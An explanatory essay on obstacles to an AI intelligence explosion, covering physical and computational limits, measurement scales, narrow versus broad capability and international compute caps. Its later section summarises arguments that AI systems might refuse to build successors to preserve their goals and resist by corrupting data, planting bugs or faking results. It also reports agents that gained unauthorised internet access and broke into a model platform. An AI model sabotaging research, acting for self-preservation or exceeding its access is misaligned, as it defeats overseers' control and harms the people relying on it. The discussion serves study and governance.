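| Energy | Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, a gigawatt data centre can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations a second | 35 to 350 billion times as many operations |
| Speed of light | Signals travel at up to 300,000 km a second, against about 100 metres a second in fast nerve fibres | 3 million times as fast |
| Energy content of matter | Quantum mechanics limits one kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second | More than 10³⁴ times as many operations |

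The limit for a kilogram of matter matters little in practice, because reaching it would require using the entire mass as energy for computing. The energy limit is more relevant to engineering, and it is far above the brain's estimated computing rate. Even if the estimates for the brain were a million times too low, the limit would still allow the data centre to do the work of at least 35,000 brains. It also applies only to operations that destroy information, many of which designers could in principle avoid.

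The speed of light limits a fast mind's size more than its power. A nerve signal at 100 metres a second crosses a brain 15 cm wide in 1.5 milliseconds, and light travels 450 km in that time. A machine 450 km wide could therefore exchange signals between its furthest parts as quickly as a brain does. One that thought a million times faster than a brain would have to be less than half a metre across, or work as many separate minds.

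An intelligence explosion would eventually run out of matter. Hutter uses "computronium" to mean the best computer that a given amount of matter could make. He distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers and stops at computronium, from an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers and stops when no more is within reach. Ord points out that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be slow. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. After a hundred years of expansion at almost the speed of light, the volume would take another 26 years to double, and after a thousand years, another 260.

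These ceilings are so high that growth could go on for a very long time before reaching them. Hutter argued that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the whole planet into computronium would reasonably approximate a true singularity. He added that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier.

### Problems on which extra intelligence achieves little

Physics limits how much a machine can compute, and some problems are so hard that even vastly more computing power helps little. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the work by about 35. With simple search, a computer a million times as fast sees only about four moves further, counting each player's moves separately. Perfect chess would require searching every possible game to its end. Hutter considers this out of reach in practice, though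 he allows that the universe might contain enough matter for it. He thinks the universe probably does not contain enough for perfect Go.

However, chess programs beat every human player even though they have not solved chess, so perfect play is not the relevant standard. The difficulty of exact solutions puts a ceiling on chess ability, but that ceiling is well above the level of the best human players.

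Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate by about 40. Ord counts chaotic systems and the behaviour of other agents among the limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage.

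On some tasks, then, the ceiling is close to what people already achieve. In the extreme case, noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly. But an intelligence explosion requires progress in AI research, and a low ceiling on some other task would not stop it. AI research is mostly unlike long-range weather forecasting, because researchers can test an idea and correct it without predicting events years ahead. It is more like forecasting when they have to guess how a large training run will turn out, and there the shortages described in the last section matter more than intelligence.

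### Hutter's bounded scale

The most direct argument for a ceiling on intelligence comes from a definition of intelligence. Hutter uses a measure, Υ (upsilon), that he developed with Shane Legg and that treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and it always lies between zero and one. An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, but computable agents can come closer and closer to it. Hutter acknowledges that this appears at face value to make an intelligence explosion impossible.

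Hutter then asks whether an apparent explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose perfect chess play has an intelligence of 1 and a program has an intelligence of t at time t. The program's intelligence rises steadily to 1, without an explosion. But on the scale 1/(1−I), where I is the original value, its intelligence goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The program plays the same games on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t.

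He is less sure about the real world. He suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage on the Υ scale might decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race, though he calls the analogy weak. The scale's weighting is a stronger reason not to assume that small differences in score are unimportant. Because simple environments count for most of the score, an agent could go from poor to excellent performance in a huge number of complicated environments, presumably including AI research, while its score barely changed.

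The most important factor is where humans are on the scale of intelligence. If we were already close to the top, machines with vast computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that we are near-optimal but cannot rule it out, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be rational given the right goal. But he observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good reason why this series should end with us.

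Hutter also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing. If intelligence has a ceiling, minds at the ceiling could differ only in speed and information. People not too far below it could then record such minds and understand them in slow motion. A speed explosion would still be an intelligence explosion in the wider sense if the fast minds did centuries of AI research in a year and this made their systems far more capable. But if the ceiling were low enough, those centuries of research would produce little improvement.

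Hutter considered an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, a view that contradicts a good deal of recent work. It is hard to dispute that an individual mind with bounded resources must have bounded intelligence. But Hutter did not estimate how far existing programs are from that bound, and the later debate over software explosions is about that distance. Davidson and Houlden collected guesses that it is many doublings of efficiency.

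### Limits of the current technology

Other ceilings on Ord's list are much lower than the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other kind of program running on the same chips. Training data could also limit a very intelligent system, because it contains little about skills that people cannot put into words. If an explosion stopped at one of these ceilings, AI systems might be much less capable than discussions of perfectly rational superintelligence assume.

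Nobody knows how far above human level these ceilings are. Hutter also warns that many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, but in realistic learning problems they stop improving before they reach the best answer. Adding chips does not help once a program has stopped improving.

A ceiling set by technology can move, unlike one set by the laws of physics. Growth could resume if AI systems invented a better kind of chip or a replacement for neural networks. In Robert Wiblin's account of the interview, Ord thinks much depends on whether progress in AI comes mainly from a long series of small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach that led to neural networks. Current models have not shown that they can produce ideas of that kind. If AI systems never do, the explosion would stop at the limit of today's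 methods until people found the next idea themselves.

### The introspection threshold

The lowest item on Ord's list is a limit in the system that starts the process. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose such a limit in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They begin with John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann believed that a machine below a critical level of complexity can only make something simpler than itself, while a machine above that level can make something equally complex or more so. His self-reproducing machine contained a complete blueprint of itself.

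Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold and that a system needs introspection to cross it. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation. They rely on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, who proved that for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). In effect, a program can work with its own source code.

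They choose an f that simulates a program for up to T steps, evaluates the result and then writes a modified version of the program. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that does all this to itself. That program outputs a second program, which can do the same, and so on. The introspection threshold conjecture is that, in this formal model, a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if the first program in the series has such a structure.

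The preprint proves that a program of this type can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. A converse result is that a self-contained program can fully direct its own modification only if it holds a description of itself and a means of reading that description. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither result guarantees that the modified programs perform any better. Whether the programs improve depends on how the system evaluates and edits itself.

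They find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. A model has not been shown to have access to its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, and there are far too many of them to fit in the text it can process at once. The standard design can perform only a limited number of computing steps in sequence in a single pass. A model's reports on its own state may also just repeat the way people talk about uncertainty. The experiments they review conflict. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour could. Another experiment tested 21 models and found no such advantage.

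They also cite evidence that self-improvement soon stalls. With Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. Other experiments found that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. This fits Ord's expectation that a fixed agent will soon run out of improvements to its own scaffold. But most of these systems leave the underlying model unchanged, so their failures are weak evidence about a laboratory where AI systems design and train new models.

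Such a laboratory might not need introspection. Its AI researchers can read and edit the code that trains the next model, and they can run a copy of the current model and observe its behavior. The training code and data are also a kind of blueprint, since they are enough to build a similar model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a self-description need not be a literal copy of every weight. If the whole laboratory is the system that improves, the threshold may be much lower than it seems for a language model alone, or the laboratory may already have crossed it.

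The conjecture also concerns a program that can reach every possible program, but an explosion only requires one that can find a long series of useful changes. Human researchers have improved AI systems for decades without being able to read or rewrite their own brains.

The preprint discusses two further obstacles from mathematical logic. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so a system cannot fully certify a successor that reasons as it does. Both results would matter to a machine that required proof before every change. Zhang and colleagues avoid them by evaluating programs over a limited number of steps and accepting approximate trust, and AI companies do something similar when they test new models before using them. Testing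 can let mistakes through, and a mistake might do serious damage in a fast series of rounds, but relying on tests does not stop improvement.

If the introspection threshold is real, an explosion is unavailable to systems below it, but the threshold puts no ceiling on systems above it. Von Neumann thought the process could become "explosive" in those systems. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the change at the threshold would be sudden or gradual, and suggest several designs that might bring AI systems closer to it.

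## Whether better AI research makes AI better at everything else

The feedback loop needs only the skills used in AI research, and those could improve enormously while others hardly change. A laboratory might build an AI system that can cut the cost of training a thousandfold but is no better than earlier systems at advising a town on how to improve a failing school. Most of the world might not notice the runaway progress in AI research for some time.

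### The correlation obstacle

Chalmers uses the term "correlation obstacle" for cases where the ability that amplifies itself improves but the abilities people care about do not improve with it. AI systems might become much better at programming, for example, without becoming correspondingly better at solving scientific or social problems.

Chalmers leaves open how much getting better at AI research would improve an AI's other abilities, but he gives a reason to expect some improvement. A system that lacks an ability may still be able to build another system that has it. The people who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not have beaten those players themselves. But they could tell whether a new version was better, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Without such a test, designers cannot easily tell whether a new system is good at a task they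 cannot do themselves.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of papers that claim recursive self-improvement, sorts them by whether their domain is verifiable, open or mixed. In a verifiable domain, tests, exact answers, simulators or labels determine whether an output is correct. In open or mixed domains, people or other AI models have to judge at least some of the outputs. Speeding up a training program is a verifiable task, because anyone can run the old and new versions and compare their times and results. Giving advice about a failing school is an open task, because the results take years, people disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can rerun the same years with different advice. Most of the October 2026 papers that the review lists are about verifiable domains.

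AI self-improvement probably works best where results can be verified. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that systems reliably improve their own outputs when they have an external signal to work from, and concluded that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification".

In a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, the economist Robin Hanson gives an older reason to doubt that gains would spread. He argues that improving many different abilities at once is very hard, because theories that improve abilities usually help with only a narrow range of them. The collection's reply is that an explosion doesn't need one breakthrough that improves everything, because an AI system could quickly make thousands of separate improvements to itself, since software is fast and easy to copy. This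 is a fair answer for abilities that the system can test, but for others it would have no quick way to tell which of its thousands of candidate improvements were real.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues build the obstacle into their model by splitting AI capability in two. Narrow capability is skill at improving algorithms, and broad capability is whatever raises economic output. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research:

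algorithmic efficiency → narrow capability → algorithmic efficiency

algorithmic efficiency → broad capability → economic output

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency therefore does not include broad capability. It requires that the direct effect of efficiency on further discoveries (1−β in Jones's notation) plus the strength of the loop through narrow capability exceed 1, which restates the condition from the section on diminishing returns.

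For broad capability to accelerate too, the total must still exceed 1 after adding a third term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. It measures how the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. Suppose 1% more efficiency at first makes AI 0.5% better at broad tasks. If this figure stays at 0.5%, the third term is zero, and broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. If the figure shrinks by 0.4% of its current value with each further 1% gain in efficiency, the third term is −0.4.

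If the other two terms add up to 1.2, efficiency accelerates, but the total for broad capability is only 0.8. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate has quadrupled, while broad capability's has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. AI would then be about 3.2 times as good at broad tasks as at the start, and it could never exceed about 3.5 times, however efficient the algorithms became.

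The extra term could be negative if larger training runs were enough to surpass people at improving algorithms but other skills needed data nobody had. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks. They expect a narrow acceleration to reach other work with checkable answers, such as mathematics and most programming. This might produce solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress stayed slow in messier fields.

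Their own estimate of the extra term for overall AI capability is close to zero, which would favour spread. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score based on many benchmarks. The index has risen by nearly the same amount with each doubling of training compute over a very wide range. But most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, so this is weak evidence about the school.

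Economic data is closer to measuring broad capability in the model's sense. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers are consistent with a narrow acceleration, but also with firms being slow to adopt a broadly capable system.

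### Singularities that depend on the measure

A graph of AI progress can shoot up towards infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system gets 90% of some kind of task right and improves by one percentage point a month, its mean time between failures will rise towards infinity as its accuracy approaches 100%.

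| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column has a singularity in month 10, when the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. Hutter's chess example in the last section used the same change of scale. Ord describes such cases with a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one singularity at the edge of the hole and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came only from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained whatever coordinates they used.

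Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either one grows without bound, so does the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so growth is singular in both or in neither, even though the same growth may look exponential in the quantity and linear in its logarithm. A measure that can rise forever is not similar to one that stops at 100%. Computing efficiency and general ability may not be similar either. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current designs succeed at tasks where no algorithm can rate the quality of an answer. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on tasks that a program can mark, and performance may level off on tasks that a program can't mark.

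METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half of the time. It is somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a system had a 1% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, its horizon would be about 69 hours, since 0.99⁶⁹ is roughly one half. If the chance fell to 0.1%, the horizon would be 693 hours, and if it fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be unable to learn continually or from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute.

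METR could not observe an infinite horizon anyway, because its tasks take people at most 16 hours and it does not regard longer estimates as usable. Ord's point is about how to read the trend. Gains in reliability still matter in practice, because a company that has to correct its AI system once a month instead of once a day can hand it much more work. But the horizon measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works, so Ord sees little reason to expect a rising horizon to rapidly shorten the rounds of self-improvement.

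The choice of scale also affects the superelasticity. If researchers measure broad capability as the percentage of tasks done correctly, the effect of better algorithms on it must shrink as the score nears 100%. The extra term then turns negative even if AI systems keep improving in ways the score does not measure.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejects the idea of a runaway general intelligence. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that intelligence is always specific to a situation and that much of it lies outside the brain. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

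Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that possible problems are not equally common in the real world. Someone who thought every sequence of heads and tails equally likely would still expect 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for learning from repeated trials, the chance of another head would be 1,001 in 1,002. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but not for simple patterns such as strict alternation, which a person would soon spot. Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world with regularities, even though none is best on every conceivable problem, so the theorem is not a sound argument against general intelligence.

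Chollet's other arguments do not depend on it. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and says that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. He therefore compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to produce more. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started without any human games and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself.

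Chollet argues that people solve hard problems mainly with the help of books, tools and one another. He says that exceptionally clever people do not gain exceptional power over the world, and that no single person can build an AI more intelligent than a human. He thinks civilization may eventually build one, but that this AI will be no more able than a person to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are too alike for the differences among them to reveal much about other minds. The limits of the cleverest chimpanzee, he argues, did not show that no human would ever walk on the Moon. He also points out that a single program overtook what civilization had learned about Go over centuries. He writes that if designing AI is different from playing Go, Chollet should explain why.

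Better AI research may improve AI more at tasks whose answers can be checked. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games without anyone judging how well it had played. Parts of AI research can also be checked this clearly, but advice to a school can't. AlphaGo Zero disproves the claim that one system can never outdo civilization, but it leaves open whether a system could do so where feedback is slow and people disagree about it.

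Chollet also claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky suggests that progress might become fifty times faster if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. This guess is quite high, because with equal weights on labour and compute, the substitution formula gives only a 32-fold speed-up even when s is zero and there is no ceiling. But Chollet's claim requires almost no speed-up, which is much harder to believe.

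### What general-purpose models have done since

In 2017, Chollet described existing AI systems as "hyper specialized", which was fair at the time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI, since it beat people at chess but could not apply its ability to anything else. Today's language models are not narrow in this sense. Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), he says that failing it shows an almost total inability to adapt. Leading models now do well on it, but Chollet regards it as the simplest possible test of its kind, so passing it shows some ability to adapt but not how much.

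Yudkowsky was therefore closer to the truth about whether one system could be good at many things. But Chollet was partly right about how it would happen. Yudkowsky had imagined an "AGI Zero" that would surpass human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed human Go. Language models instead got most of their breadth from a huge amount of human writing, which is the kind of intelligence outside the brain that Chollet had in mind. They have since improved further by teaching themselves, mainly on tasks where a program can check the answers.

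In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of task within AI research. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and had the original papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers they wrote were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had based their conclusions on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out such flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

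Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, but the result still counts against both sides of the 2017 debate. The agents were highly skilled at checkable work but lacked good judgement, contrary to what a simple extrapolation from Go would suggest. They also had more resources than they knew how to use, which doesn't fit Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck. They had six days, access to the web and $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and they finished with more than half of that money unspent.

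The experiment also shows that AI research itself includes both checkable and open-ended tasks. This matters for the model of Cunningham and colleagues, because narrow capability can run away on its own only if AI systems can sustain research mainly through the checkable tasks. If progress also depends on open-ended judgement, the feedback loop will stall until AI systems acquire some. Their abilities will then be less narrow, although good judgement about experiments may not extend to judgement about schools.

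### How narrow gains could spread

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover methods that learn from far fewer examples, and might let models keep updating themselves while in use. This could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Open tasks are hard for current methods partly because good feedback is scarce. For example, there will never be enough schools for a model that needs a million marked attempts to learn how to advise them, but a few years of records from one region might be enough for a model that needs fifty.

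The search for such a method could be a checkable task, because a laboratory can give a model ten examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and measure how well it solves the eleventh. An AI system with no intuition about schools could therefore work on the problem the same way it works on faster training programs. As Ord notes, Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. By that definition, finding such a method would increase intelligence itself, even if the search began with a narrow skill.

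*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, who objects that machines will need training in each field, and that this takes time. The collection replies that many copies of a system could gain experience at once and share what they learn. Copies advising a thousand schools could pool their results after the first year. But they would still have to wait for that year to pass, and having more results would not settle a disagreement about which schools had improved.

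Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that narrow systems would easily find a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. They think AI agents may be good at the steady progress that benchmarks record but worse at major breakthroughs like this one. If so, people might have to make the discovery that lets gains in AI research spread to other work.

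## Refusal by AI systems and prevention by people

The obstacles so far concern what AI research can achieve. An intelligence explosion might also fail to happen because the AI systems that would do the research refuse to, or because people stop them. Chalmers calls these obstacles motivational defeaters and thought them the most likely to stop an explosion.

### Why an AI might not build its successor

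Many accounts of AI risk assume that a capable AI with almost any goal would improve itself, because a more capable system would be better at achieving the goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this ignores a danger to the AI. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the usual reasons for thinking that powerful AI could threaten people:

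- A system can combine any level of capability with any goal.
- Most goals give it a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.
- Nobody knows how to reliably give a system the goals its makers intend, which is the alignment problem.

All of this is also true when the maker is an AI. An AI that builds something more capable may create a rival that takes its resources or destroys it. Salib describes AI systems as having fears and reasons, but his argument only requires that they act as if they did.

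His example is an AI that makes paper clips and could build a more capable successor. It can copy the objective people trained it on, which seems to give it an advantage over human makers. But if that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor has a reason to eliminate its maker as a competitor for metal. The two systems could instead share a single objective, but the first AI may not care about it. During training, it might have come to value bending metal, because bending earned the reward. The successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. It would then make more paper clips but, from its maker's point of view, waste metal.

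Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have observed it in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had become a goal in itself. An AI cannot easily copy goals like these into a successor, because they are scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

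An AI could also run exact copies of itself or move to faster hardware. Salib thinks the copies would compete if each cared only about what it did itself. He considers faster hardware fairly safe for the AI, although running much faster might change its goals too.

His argument is weaker for efficiency improvements. If an AI halves the compute needed to run the current model, the laboratory gets twice as much research from a system with the same goals. An AI that accepted only such improvements could still drive what Ord calls an efficiency explosion. It would not build anything more talented than itself, so Tadepalli's objection about first-year students would apply.

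### The order in which abilities arrive

Salib thinks that whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning its successor. It could acquire them in any of six orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognizes the risk, can improve itself, can align a successor | Waits until it can align a successor |
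| Recognizes the risk, can align a successor, can improve itself | Improves itself as soon as it is able to |
| Can improve itself, recognizes the risk, can align a successor | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Can improve itself, can align a successor, recognizes the risk | Improves itself without stopping |
| Can align a successor first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it is able to |

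He considers the order in the top row by far the most likely, because he expects easier problems to be solved before harder ones. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue its own goals in unexpected ways. That is most of what it needs to know to see the danger. Building an aligned successor is harder than building any successor at all, because most possible successors would not be aligned. Human abilities fit this order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

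Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, progress would not plateau, but people can already improve AI, so in that case they should have solved alignment by now.

### When refusal would fail

The usual case for self-improvement still has some force, because an AI would have to weigh the danger against the benefit. Suppose it expects to achieve 10% of what it wants without building a successor. A successor that shared its goals would achieve 90%, and one that did not would achieve nothing it values. Building the successor would then achieve more on average if the chance of aligning it is above one in nine. If the AI could achieve 60% without a successor, the chance would have to be above two in three.

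An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon can achieve very little by itself, so it might accept a low chance of success. Salib mentions replacement as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human progress, but it also gives an AI a reason to shape the next model itself.

An AI also doesn't need a complete solution to alignment before it starts improving itself. It might make a small change, test whether the new version still pursues the same goals, and repeat. But the risks would add up. If each round had a 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty rounds would be about 40%.

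Salib's argument also assumes that the AI cares what happens after its current task. A system that only wants to finish speeding up a training program has no reason to care what the next model does. Another system might want a certain outcome in the world and not mind which system brings it about. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that such an AI might gladly accept replacement by a perfectly aligned successor. He expects most AI goals to be self-referential because training rewards a system for what it does itself. But training on short tasks might equally produce a system that cares about nothing beyond them.

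Existing AI systems can explain the risk without refusing to help. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already set out the argument, including the version in which one AI endangers another. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. This shows that understanding the danger isn't enough for a pause, but it doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which is about systems that have goals to protect and could improve AI without people.

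The biggest gap in the argument is that developers can improve AI themselves. A laboratory whose model refused could retrain it, use another model, or return the work to its human staff. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels without self-improving systems. His argument also does not cover tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and he calls the possibility that people could use them to improve AI a serious danger.

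AI systems would therefore have to resist as well as refuse if they were to stop an explosion. Salib suggests that they could corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs, damage hardware and produce false results that lead to dead ends. He expects AI systems to cooperate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first, identical copies could predict each other, and they might be able to show each other their code.

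An incident in 2026 supports part of this. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI systems can therefore cooperate on a large scale without permission. But these agents were not refusing to work on their successors, and nothing in the incident suggests they wanted to slow AI research.

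An AI that fully shared its developers' goals would not sabotage work they wanted done, so such sabotage would be a sign of misalignment. Chan and colleagues list AI systems that "poison" the development of their successors as one way people could lose control. Even successful resistance might only delay an explosion, because by Salib's own reasoning the AI systems would resume self-improvement once they had learned to align their successors.

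### Which parts of the loop people can restrict

Preventing an intelligence explosion does not require stopping all AI research, because the feedback loop relies on several activities that governments could restrict separately. Some of these activities are much easier to monitor than others.

| Part of the loop | Possible restriction | How inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
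| Chips | Keep large clusters in declared buildings and track new chips | Sales records, power use, visits to factories and data centres | Small clusters are hard to find |
| Large training runs | Ban or license runs above a set amount of computing | Inspectors on site, power and network measurements, repeats of declared jobs | Better algorithms achieve more with less computing |
| Experiments | Allow only approved methods, and pause particular jobs | Review of code and training data | Many experiments are small |
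| Automated research | Require human approval, isolated networks or a speed limit | Auditors inside companies, reports on how AI systems are used | Inspectors must know what a model is working on, not just that it is running |
| Human research | Ban work on more efficient general-purpose AI | Interviews, whistleblowers, employment records | Ideas leave few physical traces |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed proposal. It identifies chips as the best place to start because their supply chain depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find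 because of their size and power use, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether governments could find clusters of 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find.

Inspectors can also distinguish training from inference (running an existing model). With 2025 algorithms, large training runs need much faster connections between chips than inference does. A data centre with slow connections could therefore serve customers but not train a large model.

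Automated research is harder to restrict because it consists largely of inference. An AI that designs a better training method may run on the same kind of chips, in the same building, as one that helps a customer with a spreadsheet. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) objects that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. If a manager approves a thousand changes a day without understanding them, the company might satisfy the wording of the rule while its AI systems improve themselves almost unchecked.

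### The draft agreement of 2025

An earlier proposal for a worldwide limit, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers enforcement in much more detail. It sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs during training.

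- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, all training runs would be illegal. Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded this limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers would not need permission.

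Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. This would prevent large modifications to models whose weights are already public and can't be withdrawn.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer using unmonitored chips would take a long time to exceed the main limit.

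The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Countries outside it would have no access to AI chips or the machines that make them. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues believe that such an agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that the political will did not exist.

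They also acknowledge its drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain power nobody could check.

The draft assumes that governments will act before AI systems can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that inference with the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that later systems might require controls on inference, which would be more invasive. Anthropic has since reported, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, that AI systems complete about a quarter of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. An agreement reached now would probably need those controls.

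### How a fixed compute cap loses its force

A cap on training compute limits capability only if algorithms stay the same. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then three years after the cap begins, a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the figure is 1,000.

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from historical data. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Tenfold annual growth is hypothetical, but automated research could produce it. If AI systems doubled the pace of discovery, two years of threefold gains would happen in one year, making a ninefold gain.

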